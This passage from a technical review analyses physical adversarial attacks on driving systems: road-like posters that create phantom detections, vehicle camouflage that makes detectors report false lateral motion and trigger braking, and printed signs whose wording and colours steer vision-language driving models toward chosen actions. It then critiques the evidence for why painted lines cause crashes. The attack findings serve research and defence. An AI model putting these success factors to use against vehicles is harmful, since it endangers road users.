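The photograph of a vehicle fooled the detectors far more often than a random poster did, so a flat picture of a car can be enough for a detector to report a car. But the road-like posters, which look like asphalt to a person, fooled all six detectors more often than the photograph did. So visible resemblance to a vehicle helps but is not necessary. Wang and colleagues measured the posters' similarity to the road with LPIPS, a score that a neural network calculates, and did not ask drivers what they noticed.

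They also tested a printed road-like poster with a detector trained for their own camera:

| Condition | Success rate | Detections / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 49.4% | 170 / 344 |
| Partly covered | 43.8% | 92 / 210 |
| Wrinkled | 40.2% | 103 / 256 |
| Shade | 28.3% | 78 / 276 |
| Indoors | 19.5% | 57 / 292 |

The researchers conclude that lighting, printing errors and reflections, which all affect overall colour, are critical to success, and that local damage usually only moves the false object. The figures broadly support this. Shade lowered the rate by 21 percentage points, while wrinkles lowered it by nine and partial covering by six. But shade changes brightness and contrast as well as colour, and the researchers didn't vary the printed colours separately. They also report that such changes affect vivid posters less, but give no matching rates for those posters.

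Some of these sensitivities are specific to one trained version of a detector. After two more rounds of training the detector on images that contained the posters, the vivid poster succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, and the road-like posters in about 20%. Vividness had made that single poster more effective, but also easier for the detector to learn to ignore.

The main test used separate frames, so it did not measure how long a false object would last. It also used a low confidence threshold, 0.1, for counting detections. A driving system might well discard a low-confidence object that appears in only one or two frames, and detector errors do not reliably predict what the car will do.

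### Viewing angle as the active property

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a fixed texture for the body of another vehicle so that, as the viewing angle changed, a 3D detector placed that vehicle further and further from its true position. Tracking software could then register the growing error as the vehicle cutting in, and the planner would brake. The attack relies on the changing viewpoint, which most designers of physical patterns treat as an obstacle because a pattern has to keep working as the car moves past it.

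For each of three successive frames, they measured

dₖ = (ĉₖ − cₖ) · u

where cₖ is the centre of the detected vehicle without the camouflage, ĉₖ is the centre with it, and u is the direction in which the search tried to move it. A convincing false movement requires d₁ < d₂ < d₃. A constant error of half a metre would put the vehicle in the wrong place without making it appear to move sideways.

Ju and colleagues' main tests covered an SUV and a sedan, three detectors and two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. They tested each camouflage on recorded scenes not used to optimise it. The average errors were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in the first, second and third frames, and the error grew from frame to frame in 70.8% of tests. The largest average for any combination of vehicle and detector was 0.70 metres, in the third frame. Hard braking, defined as at least 3 m/s², occurred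 in up to 66.7% of tests, with averages of 55.3% and 62.2% for the two sets of software. The 0.70-metre error and the 66.7% braking rate come from different vehicles.

The paper's headline rate of 87.5% corresponds to seven successes in eight scenes. It comes from an easier test, in which the researchers optimised and tested the camouflage on the same scenes.

Some evidence suggests that viewing angle is responsible. Errors were generally larger in scenes where the angle changed more, but the scenes also differed in distance, speed and light. The angle changes fastest when two cars pass close to each other, which also makes the camouflage larger in the image. When the researchers removed the filter that selected scenes with a large change in angle, the error in the third frame fell from 0.68 to 0.48 metres, and hard braking fell from 57.5% to 35.0% with one set of software and from 65.0%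 to 51.7% with the other. But removing the filter also changes which scenes are included, so distance, speed and light may have changed too.

A more direct test would keep the scenes fixed and redraw the camouflage so that it looked the same to the camera in all three frames. If the false movement disappeared, the changing view would be its cause.

Some of the braking may have little to do with false movement. When Ju and colleagues removed the part of the objective that moved the detected vehicle, the final error was only 0.12 metres, but hard braking still occurred in 15.8% and 23.3% of tests. Testing an unoptimised texture on the same vehicles would show how much braking occurs without optimisation.

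The effect also depended on the detector. A camouflage optimised for one detector, when tested on another, moved the vehicle by at most 0.13 metres in the third frame. The faint pixel changes in *Off the Rails* also had almost no effect on planners of a different design, so these patterns seem to exploit details of particular networks. They would probably transfer better if the detectors shared a simple sensitivity, such as to strong contrast.

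### Signs and vision-language driving models

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The model may describe the scene, answer questions about it and name the next action. The meaning of written words in the scene can therefore affect what the car does.

Words seem to make little difference to conventional traffic-sign recognisers. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) generated images of stop signs with one feature missing. Signs without the usual shape fooled the recognisers in 62% of tests, and signs without the usual colour in 69%, but removing the text had less effect. People, however, recognised only 19% of the signs without text. The experiment used only three generated images per variant.

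The clearest comparison of attributes for vision-language models comes from Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*. They added signs to nuScenes images and gave the images to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, using questions from a driving system called DriveLM. An attack succeeded if the model named the action that the sign was meant to produce. The search chose among ten wordings and optimised the colours of the letters and the background. To separate the two, they ran it with only one of them optimised:

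| Model | Random wording, optimised colours | Candidate wordings, plain colours | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

Burbano and colleagues conclude that content matters more than colour, but for driving the difference is modest. For GPT-4o, optimising the wording as well as the colours added 26 percentage points, while optimising the colours as well as the wording added 18. For InternVL2.5, the gains were 12 and 5 points. In one example, changing only the colours made an ineffective sign work. The InternVL2.5 results should also be read cautiously because, on a separate set of images with no sign, the model still named the target action in 33% of cases.

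The random wordings came from the same list as the optimised ones, so the table compares different ways of giving an instruction, not an instruction with a meaningless sign. A sign with the same colours but scrambled letters would better test whether the meaning matters. Some evidence that it does comes from individual examples, without success rates, in which signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the chosen action. These signs kept the same meaning but had different letter shapes.

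The sign's position had no consistent effect. Burbano and colleagues placed printed signs on or beside a vehicle blocking the way and photographed them from a small robot car. GPT-4o gave the target answer in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%. These differences are small compared with the reported spread between tests. They did not vary the sign's size.

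The models act on only some of the text they can read. In examples from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model turned in response to an irrelevant advertisement but drove past a real road-closure sign. Whether a model acts on a sign may depend on the scene and the model's instructions as well as the sign's wording.

*GridDriver* (2026) tested the effect of language in a more controlled way, by changing the text given directly to a planner without changing the images. Hazard warnings shortened the planned path even when there was no hazard, and messages that the way was clear lengthened it even when the way was blocked. This is good evidence that the meaning of text can override what the camera shows, at least in this planner. The test doesn't show how often the planner would read and act on the same message on a roadside sign.

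### Whether angle and spacing still matter

None of these studies repeated the sweep of line angles and gaps, so they can't show that current models are insensitive to either. The way researchers optimise textures also tends to hide such sensitivities. To make a pattern work from many positions, they usually maximise its average effect over random changes t in its placement or view:

max over δ: E[ L( t(δ) ) ]

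Here δ is the texture and L measures the damage. *Off the Rails* included rotations and shifts among the changes, and Ju and colleagues varied the vehicle's position and direction. Such a search favours textures that work across a range of angles. A texture that worked only at 100 degrees would score badly, even if the model were extremely sensitive to that angle.

Geometry clearly still has some influence. Wang and colleagues widened 3-metre-long posters from 1.5 to 2 metres, which raised the success rate on one detector from 31.3% to 49.4%. Lengthening the wider poster to 4 metres raised the rate to 62.6%, but another metre added only five points. Viewing angle, also a geometric property, was already part of the painted-line problem.

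Angle and spacing could also help to describe optimised textures. Two parallel lines are a simple texture with one direction and one spacing. A complex texture contains many directions and spacings, and researchers could measure the strength of each, remove some and test the model again. That would show whether the optimised patches work through a few dominant edges or depend on their whole arrangement.

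For vision-language models, position and size probably matter mainly because they determine whether the model can read a sign. Exact layout may matter less in these models. In a closed-loop case described in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), a driving model approaching a stationary car still slowed down after the researchers shuffled its visual tokens, the lists of numbers that represent parts of the image. It did not react when they removed the visual input altogether. This was a single scene, and each token may have kept some information about its original position.

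Learned texture, viewpoint and meaning are therefore additional variables, and there is evidence linking each to a different kind of failure. The patches on vehicles caused frontal collisions, the posters produced false obstacles, the camouflage caused braking and the signs changed the chosen action. Angle and spacing are still sensible variables for studying how marks on the road make a car leave its lane. A first test in NAVSIM would take fairly little computation, because each planner processes a scene only once per pattern. Running the 375 double-line patterns on a 12-scene log with all four planners would require 18,000 planned paths and no new driving.

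## From collision statistics to claims about the network

A sweep yields a collision rate for every combination of pattern parameters it covers. These rates form a response surface that any account of how the network works has to reproduce. For example, if the collision rate changes with a line's angle while the amount of paint in the image stays constant, the network can't be responding only to the amount of paint.

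But networks that work differently inside can produce the same surface. The ReLU function gives a simple example:

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x

A network with two opposing units, one active for positive x and the other for negative x, has the same output as a network that passes x on unchanged, so we can't distinguish them by testing inputs and outputs. We can infer even less about a network from collision rates than from steering outputs, because a crash also depends on the car's motion and on what stands beside the road. Two networks could steer differently in most frames and still crash on the same patterns.

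Input-output tests can still separate two explanations that imply different behaviour on patterns nobody has tried yet.

### Five explanations of the peak between 90 and 115 degrees

On the right-hand bend, the double lines that caused the most collisions were rotated 90 to 115 degrees. Boloor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the lines' resemblance to a curb. The angle would also matter under at least four other explanations.

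Lines at these angles may put more paint in front of the camera, or keep it there for longer. A small piece of road at distance d covers an image area proportional to 1/d³, whichever way the paint on it points. A long line is different, because its near end looks much larger than its far end. Compared with a line of length L lying across the road at distance d, the same line turned to point along the road covers more of the image by a factor of

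1 / (1 − (L/2d)²)²

For a six-metre line, that is 9% more at 15 metres and 78% more at six metres. The far end also stays in view for another three metres of driving, or about five frames at 20 km/h. This explanation could work if the strongest lines ran along the road, but not if they ran across it, because lines across the road put the least paint in view. In either case, it doesn't explain why the peak includes 115 degrees but not 65.

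The lines may instead have covered the real centre line, which the network seems to follow on the unmarked bend. A line at an angle α to the road extends L · sin α sideways. On a road of width W, a line at a random position therefore touches the centre line with a probability of about

L · sin α / W

For six-metre lines on an eight-metre road, the probability is 75% for lines straight across the road, 68% for lines 25 degrees from straight across, and 13% for lines within 10 degrees of the road's direction. Collisions would then peak for lines across the road even if the network did not respond to angle. But that peak would be broad and symmetrical, whereas the reported one is 25 degrees wide and lopsided. The curve of the centre line could shift the peak but would hardly make it that narrow.

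Another possibility is that some early filters respond to edges at a certain angle in the image, and training linked those filters to steering left. This explanation fits best if the strongest lines lay across the road, because their slopes in the image would then have been similar.

Finally, the training images presumably contained nothing like two black bands. A network's output for such an unfamiliar input may be arbitrary, but it may also be fairly predictable. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often move towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data, and this constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, that guess is the average answer. Here that is the average steering on lane-following stretches, which is probably near zero.

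The lane-following results don't fit well with the explanation that the network lost its cue, because the steering went past zero on the right-hand bend and no car left the road on the outside of the left-hand one. The junction tests fit it better. Lines made turning cars go straight in about a quarter of runs, but made right-turning cars turn left in only 1.4%. A network that had lost its cue might well go straight, whereas one avoiding a curb on its right should turn left more often. The evidence is weak, though, because those tests used other branches of the network and counted only runs without an infraction.

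The training procedure makes both the last explanation and the one about the centre line less likely. Codevilla and colleagues masked random rectangles in the training images, each covering about 1% of the image (equivalent to a block about 13 pixels square), so the network was trained to steer with parts of the road missing. But random blocks would rarely form a long band or hide most of the centre line, so this training may not have helped much against painted lines.

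### Predictions that separate the explanations

Each test in this table starts from a strong pattern and changes one property. The entries show the results we would expect if the explanation on the left were the whole cause.

| Explanation | Vary angle, keep paint in view equal | White lines instead of black | Dashes with the same total paint | Move lines off the centre line | Mirror the lines within the lane |
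|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a curb | Peak remains | Depends on colour of real curbs | Much weaker | Still steers left | Steers right |
| More paint in view | Peak disappears | Weaker if only dark paint matters | No change | No change | Still steers left |
| Centre line covered | Peak only where lines cover it | No change | Weaker | Effect disappears | Depends on what they cover |
| Edge at a certain angle | Peak remains | Depends on the filter | Slightly weaker | Still steers left | No effect, or steers right |
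| Unfamiliar input | No clear prediction | Weaker, as white markings are familiar | No change | No change | Same steering as before |

Inverting the contrast would be a hard test to interpret for edges. A black line has a light-to-dark edge on one side and a dark-to-light edge on the other, and a white line has the same two edges with their positions swapped. A filter that responds to a single edge would therefore react almost as before, but one line's width away. A filter that responds to a whole dark stripe would be inactive, because the ReLU sets its negative sum to zero. To test the curb explanation this way, researchers would first have to measure whether the town's curbs look lighter or darker than the asphalt, because otherwise they could count either result as support.

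The curb and edge explanations are the hardest to separate, and only the dashes help much. Two further tests would separate them better. The experimenter could place a real curb from the simulator across the lane at an angle outside the peak. The car should steer away from it if the network recognises curbs, but not if it only responds to edges at about 100 degrees. The experimenter could also test a boundary between two shades of asphalt at 100 degrees, which has the right edge but looks little like a curb. If the car steered away from that boundary, the result would favour the edge explanation.

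The table also gives little evidence about whether unfamiliar input or the amount of paint in view causes the failures. Testing larger and darker patterns would help distinguish them. If the amount of paint is the cause, the change in steering should keep growing. If the network is reverting to a constant because the input is unfamiliar, the steering should level off at the same value on left-hand and right-hand bends.

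Mirroring the whole scene is less useful than mirroring the lines alone. Codevilla and colleagues did not mirror training images, so a mirrored street, with the car in the left lane, is unfamiliar to the network. An experimenter would first have to check that the network can drive the mirrored street without the lines.

Several of these explanations could hold at once. Covering the centre line might remove the cue for turning right while an edge pulls the steering to the left, and each test would then remove only part of the effect. Recording the steering in each frame would therefore be better than counting crashes.

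### How much one result should change our beliefs

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation Hᵢ after a result E:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) · P(Hⱼ)

P(Hᵢ) is the probability of explanation Hᵢ before the result E, and P(E | Hᵢ) is how likely the result would be if that explanation were true. The sum covers all the explanations, so a result that is likely under most of them changes their probabilities little.

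Suppose each of the five explanations starts with a probability of 20%. The likelihoods in the table and the last three results are invented. The final column shows the probability of the curb explanation, updated after each result.

| Result | Curb | Paint | Centre line | Edge | Unfamiliar | Curb explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions depend on angle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 24% |
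| Car still steers left with lines off the centre line | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Mirrored lines make the car steer right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 54% |
| Boundary between two asphalt shades has no effect | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 80% |

The first result has a likelihood of 0.8 under the curb explanation, but it raises that explanation's probability by only four percentage points. The average likelihood across the five explanations is 0.66, so the probability grows by a factor of 0.8 / 0.66, or about 1.2. The last result is slightly less likely under the curb explanation, but it raises the explanation's probability by 26 points because it nearly rules out the main remaining alternative.

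The peak between 90 and 115 degrees is evidence of the first kind. Its narrowness and lopsidedness count against explanations based on the amount of paint or the centre line, but do little to distinguish an explanation based on a curb from one based on an edge.

This calculation assumes that the list of explanations is complete and that, under any one explanation, the results are independent of each other. If we reserve 20% of the prior probability for an explanation nobody has thought of, and give it a likelihood of 0.5 for every result, the curb explanation ends at 68% instead of 80%.

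### Shared failures of two networks

Boloor and colleagues observed that some patterns caused infractions with both the imitation network and the reinforcement learning network, and called this transferability. This might suggest that both networks had learned the same vulnerable feature, such as a detector for curbs. The reinforcement learning network had a reason to learn about curbs, since its training penalised overlap with the sidewalk.

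But even an overlap well above chance could have other causes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both networks in the same town, which has 2.9 kilometres of road. The imitation network learned from about 14 hours of driving, or 280 kilometres at 20 km/h, which is nearly 100 times the length of the town's roads. The reinforcement learning network practised for the equivalent of 12 days. Both networks may have come to rely on how this simulator draws asphalt, markings and shadows, so paint could disrupt their driving even if curbs played no part.

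Differences between places can also make two networks' failures overlap more than chance would seem to predict. Suppose that on an exposed bend 60% of patterns disrupt one network and 80% the other, while on a straight road the rates are 10% and 20%. If the two networks fail independently in each place, the expected overlap is 48% on the bend and 2% on the straight road, an average of 25%. But multiplying the pooled rates, 35% and 50%, gives a chance overlap of only 17.5%. The difference could be mistaken for a weakness the networks share, although it arises only because both fail more often on the bend.

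| Explanation of shared failures | Test and expected result |
|---|---|
| Shared feature, such as curbs | The patterns also disrupt networks trained on differently drawn towns with curbs |
| Shared simulator imagery | The overlap shrinks when one network trains on different textures and lighting |
| Dangerous places | The overlap falls to the chance level within each place |

### The greater danger on right-hand bends

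The high collision rate on right-hand bends could come from a weak representation of right turns in the network, or from the training data, the road layout or the surroundings.

Codevilla and colleagues gave each route command an equal share of every training batch. But gentle left and right bends both fall under the command to follow the lane, so this did not balance them against each other. If the training drives contained fewer right-hand bends, the network might have learned them less well. None of these papers reports how many bends of each kind the drives contained.

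The layout matters because Boloor and colleagues used right-hand traffic. A car in the right lane takes the inside of a right-hand bend and the outside of a left-hand one. If the centre line has a radius of 20 metres and the lanes are four metres wide, the car's path has a radius of 18 metres on a right-hand bend and 22 metres on a left-hand one, so it curves 22% more sharply on the right-hand bend. A car that stops turning for 10 metres ends up about 2.8 metres outside its path on the right-hand bend, compared with 2.3 metres on the left-hand one.

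| Explanation of the difference | Test and expected result |
|---|---|
| Fewer right-hand bends in training | The difference shrinks after retraining with equal numbers |
| Tighter path in right-hand traffic | The difference shrinks on bends where both lanes have the same radius |
| Obstacles beside the road | Collisions differ, but the steering errors do not |

The last explanation has some support from Yang and colleagues' 40 scenarios, where right turns had higher penalties but mostly smaller deviations.

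A test that separates these explanations has to mirror only the training data, only the lanes or only the obstacles. Building a mirrored town and retraining the network there would swap all three together, so left-hand bends should become the more dangerous ones whatever the cause.

### Rules about failures from scene parameters

Researchers have tested rival explanations for object detectors' failures in this way. Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2018) introduced Scenic, a programming language that describes a scene by ranges of parameters, such as a car's position, colour and heading. They generated random scenes from these ranges and rendered them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. To debug a detector, they started with an image in which it had reported three cars instead of one. They then wrote variants that kept most of the scene fixed and changed the rest, and generated 150 images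 for each.

Changing only the car's model and colour raised the detector's precision, the share of reported cars that were real, from 33.3% in the original image to 80.3%. Later rounds compared more specific causes:

| Comparison | Precision |
|---|---|
| Vary background / also vary model and colour | 50.5% / 61.3% |
| Any position at the same viewing angle / any position and angle | 58.9% / 67.5% |
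| Any position at the same viewing angle / only close positions | 58.9% / 52.4% |
| Close positions / close positions with varied model | 53.1% / 58.6% |

Fremont and colleagues conclude that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the model mattered little when the car was close. Their design would also work well for painted lines, because each round tests an explanation the previous round left open. But the differences are small. If each reported car counts as an independent observation, the margin of error on a difference is eight or nine points, and only the difference in the first comparison clearly exceeds that.

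Retraining gave some further evidence that the closeness of the car contributed to the failure. Replacing 10% of the training images with pictures of close cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the image that the model had originally failed on instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated the search for such causes, using the same detector architecture and game. For each of four traffic scenarios, they generated 950 images, recorded whether the detector succeeded and ran programs that derive rules from the scene parameters. To check a rule about failures, they generated 500 new images that satisfied it. In one scenario, the failure rate rose from 34.7% to 87.2% when the other car was a particular model, within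 8.84 metres and beyond a certain map coordinate. The researchers call it counter-intuitive that the detector failed on close cars and did well on distant ones, but this result agrees with the earlier debugging experiment.

Because the program chose the parameters at random, the higher failure rate is good evidence that the combination makes failures more likely, but it doesn't show that every part of the rule matters. The camera stood in a fixed place, so the map coordinate and the distance largely measured the same thing. The rules also cannot include a cause that nobody recorded. In another scenario, the game added pedestrians that the program had not requested, and the detector often reported them as cars. The best rule there raised the failure rate only from 27.7% to 44.9%.

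Kim and colleagues also recorded which units inside the detector were active and used these activation patterns to refine their rules. The activations helped with rules about correct detections. For failures, rules derived without them were usually better, because no activation pattern matched more than 27.6% of the failures in any scenario. Even where the activations helped, the rules described scenes, not what the units represented.

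A rule about painted lines would have the same limit. It could include a range of angles and gaps, but not the lines' resemblance to a curb, unless someone added a measure of that resemblance. One candidate is the share of the painted pixels that a segmentation network labels as sidewalk. If this share predicted the steering better than the angle did, that would support the curb explanation.

Recent methods mostly vary how they find and use the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026) generates Scenic programs automatically from specified manoeuvres and positions. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) fits a decision tree to test results and explains failures by the conditions that lead to a predicted failure. If no branch predicts a failure, the method uses the branch closest to one, so the explanation may describe cases the tree predicts to be safe. DeCaF, the method in *Towards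 Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026), learns a model from passed and failed tests and uses it to find changes that turn a failure into a pass.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions for reproducing a failure from those for preventing it. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of scene elements that causes the same failure when everything else is absent. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents the failure. In the paper's example, a simulated car hits an obstacle on a crowded track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

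With 400 simulation runs per failure, their method found a version without the crash every time in the simpler of two simulators. Random changes did too, but their method usually changed the scene less. In the other simulator, it also succeeded more often than random changes or DeCaF did.

The same distinction applies to the painted lines. If white lines at the same angle still cause a crash, darkness isn't necessary, but darkness might still be enough to cause a crash at another angle. Angle is harder to test than an obstacle because it can't be removed from a line. The experimenter has to choose a harmless angle for comparison, and the result may depend on that choice.

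Yaacov and colleagues treat the neural controller as a black box, so their explanations name obstacles rather than internal features. *Bug2Scenario* goes further by having a language model propose causes in ordinary words, along with its uncertainty and the conditions that later tests should preserve. These proposals are candidates, and new simulation runs determine whether a generated scenario reproduces the failure. "The network mistook the lines for a curb" is also a candidate, and Boloor and colleagues' collision statistics do not include the runs that would test it.

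## Deconvolution images and the claim that the lines are seen as a curb

Collision counts cannot show what a network's activations represent, so Boloor and colleagues also examined the imitation network with a deconvolution method called DeconvNet. They applied it to three camera frames and, after comparing the results, claimed that the network mistook the painted lines for a curb.

### From an activation back to pixels

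Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used DeconvNet to find out what the middle layers of an image classifier respond to. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run an image through the network and compute the activations in every layer.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling, if the layer has any. Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest activation in each small group of neighbours. The forward pass records the position of each maximum, called a switch, and the method puts the value back there.
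4. Replace negative values with zero, as a ReLU does.
5. Apply the layer's filters in reverse. On the way up, a filter turns a patch of values into one sum. On the way down, the method multiplies the whole filter by one value and adds the result to the patch.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until reaching the pixels.

For example, if a filter consists of the numbers −1, 0 and 1 and the chosen activation is 5, step 5 writes −5, 0 and 5 into three neighbouring pixels. The result looks like the dark-to-bright edge that the filter responds to.

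Zeiler and Fergus justify step 4 by noting that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so reconstructed activations should not be negative either. This step makes DeconvNet different from an ordinary derivative, and much of the later criticism concerns it.

They interpreted each feature map from its nine strongest activations across a large set of photographs, rather than from a single image. They showed the nine projections beside the matching pieces of the photographs. In one case the pieces seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to the grass in the background.

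### Three ways back through a ReLU

A derivative, or plain gradient, measures how much a chosen value would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Calculating it also means going backwards through the filters, and in a network without pooling it differs from DeconvNet only at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced a third method, guided backpropagation, which combines the two methods' ReLU rules and was designed for networks without max-pooling.

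Let y be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and R the value passed back to it from the layer above.

| Method | Value that continues downwards |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if y > 0, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

A network with two pixels shows the difference. Suppose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and three units feed one higher unit u:

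h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1

h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) = 0

u = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃) = 5

If we start with a value of 1 at u, the three lower units receive 2, −1 and 3, which are their weights.

| Method | Values after the ReLUs of h₁, h₂, h₃ | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, −1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DeconvNet | 2, 0, 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

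Only the plain gradient gives the true rates of change, since u equals x₁ + 3x₂ for images close to this one. DeconvNet gives the first pixel a negative value, although brightening that pixel would raise u. This error occurs because DeconvNet drops the negative influence of h₂ and sends a value through h₃, which was inactive and contributed nothing to u.

If we swap the pixels, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the activation u rises to 9 and the plain gradient changes to −1 and 5. DeconvNet gives −1 and 5, as it did for the first image, because its rule never uses y. In practice the method starts from the activation rather than from 1, so the second picture would be stronger than the first but have the same pattern. Max-pooling switches would carry some information about the image on the way down, but this example has no max-pooling, and the driving network seems to have none either.

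### Three frames from the driving network

Boloor and colleagues attached a reversed copy to each of the network's eight convolutional blocks, which consist of a convolution, batch normalisation and a ReLU. They then took the 200 strongest activations in the fifth block, under 1% of its roughly 25,000, and projected them down to the pixels. They did this for one frame in each of three cases:

| Frame | Steering output | What the projection highlights |
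|---|---|---|
| Right-hand bend, no painted lines | +0.58 | The curve of the double yellow line |
| Right-hand bend, two black lines | −0.18 | The painted lines |
| Left-hand bend, no painted lines | −0.24 | The curb |

They chose the 200 strongest activations on the grounds that the strongest ones dominate a network's decisions and that 200 are enough to cover the important ones. They report no test of either claim. A simple test would be to set the other activations in the fifth block to zero, run the rest of the network and see whether the steering stays near −0.18.

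They chose the fifth block as a compromise. They argue that shallower blocks do not fully capture how features relate to each other, while deeper blocks have so few non-zero activations that deconvolution becomes invalid. The second reason is odd, because Zeiler and Fergus set all activations but one to zero before projecting. Deeper blocks would also have been more relevant, since they are closer to the steering output.

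The researchers used one frame per case because, they say, the network decides solely on the current camera image. A single frame does contain all the visual information behind that frame's steering, although the speed and the route command matter too. But the car crashed because of its steering over many frames. The researchers logged the camera image in every frame of their experiments, so at 60 to 100 frames per run, the 375 double-line patterns would have produced 22,500 to 37,500 images. The case study uses only one image of a road with painted lines, and the paper does not explain how they picked it.

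### The curb explanation as an argument

Their reasoning is easier to assess when we write it out as premises and a conclusion:

1. The strongest activations in the fifth block largely determine the steering.
2. DeconvNet shows which parts of the image produced those activations.
3. On the right-hand bend with painted lines, those parts are the lines and no longer the yellow centre line.
4. On the left-hand bend, those parts are the curb, and the curb makes the network steer left.
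5. The projections for the painted lines and for the curb look similar.
6. Therefore the network mistakes the painted lines for a curb and steers left to avoid it.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the five premises, even if they are all true. Two things can produce similar projections because both are long edges in a similar part of the image. The argument also needs the premise that two things produce similar projections only when the network represents them as the same kind of object.

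The wording of the claim varies in strength. Within a single paragraph, Boloor and colleagues "speculate" that the network recognises the lines as a curb, then write that the left-hand bend "confirms" this, and then that the similarity "suggests" it. In the conference abstract, they use deconvolution to "demonstrate" that the attacks work by causing activations like those of other driving scenarios, while in the journal abstract the attacks only "appear to work" this way. Both abstracts are more cautious than the case study, because activations could resemble those of a left-hand bend without representing a curb.

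### Strong activations and the steering output

The projection does not depend on the steering. It starts in the fifth block and goes down, while the three remaining blocks and the fully connected layers above them compute the steering. If we replaced all the weights above the fifth block with random numbers, the car could no longer drive, but the deconvolution images would not change.

The route command gives a more realistic example. In Codevilla and colleagues' network, the branches for different commands share the same convolutional layers. For one camera frame, the commands to follow the lane and to turn right at the next intersection can produce very different steering, but the deconvolution image would be identical. The image alone therefore cannot explain why the output was −0.18 and not +0.58.

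Boloor and colleagues bridge this gap by assuming that strong activations dominate the decision. To a first approximation, though, the contribution of an activation aₖ to the steering s is

aₖ · ∂s/∂aₖ

If each unit of an activation changes the steering by 0.001, an activation of 10 contributes 0.01. If each unit of another activation changes the steering by −0.05, an activation of 2 contributes −0.1. Selecting activations by strength would keep the first and might drop the second, although the second affects the steering ten times as much.

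The strength of an activation is also partly arbitrary. For any positive number c,

max(0, c · z) = c · max(0, z)

We could therefore adjust the batch normalisation of one feature map in the fifth block so that all its activations became ten times larger, and divide the sixth block's weights for that map by ten. The network would steer exactly as before on every image, but that map would now supply many more of the 200 strongest activations. Two networks that drive identically could thus produce different deconvolution images.

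In two of three photographs, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest response in their classifier was a poor guide to what the classifier relied on. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how much each position reduced the probability of the correct class. They also recorded which feature map in the top convolutional layer responded most strongly. In a picture of a dog, the strongest map responded to the dog's face, and covering the face reduced the probability most. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to a wheel. In the third picture, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the classifier depended on the dog. Three pictures are too few to estimate how often this mismatch occurs, and 200 activations from many maps probably cover more of what matters than one map does.

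### What the comparison between frames lacks

The claim that the curb makes the network steer left is based only on the frame from the left-hand bend, where the projection highlighted the curb and the steering was −0.24. But a network following the centre line would also have steered left on that bend. Straight roads in the simulator presumably have curbs too, and the network drives along them without steering away. If a projection from a straight road also highlighted the curb, that would show that a strong response to a curb is not enough to turn the car.

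Boloor and colleagues judged the similarity of the projections by eye. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes this as a major limitation of visualisation methods, because the interpretation is subjective and usually relies on visual inspection by the people who made the method. Boloor and colleagues already suspected that the lines looked like a curb when they judged the images. They could have reduced this problem by shuffling projections from many frames and asking people who did not know the hypothesis to sort them.

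The study also includes no projection of a pattern that failed to disrupt the car. This is the most serious omission, because the sweep could have supplied such patterns. Two black lines on grey asphalt have high contrast, so they might produce strong activations at any angle. If projections of harmless pairs also highlight the black lines, the highlighting doesn't explain the crash. The curb explanation becomes much more plausible if those projections highlight the yellow line instead, as on the unmarked road, because then something about the harmful angles changes what the fifth block responds to.

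### Whether DeconvNet mostly redraws the input

A more general objection is that these images may contain little besides the input. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet partly recover the input image, whatever the network's output.

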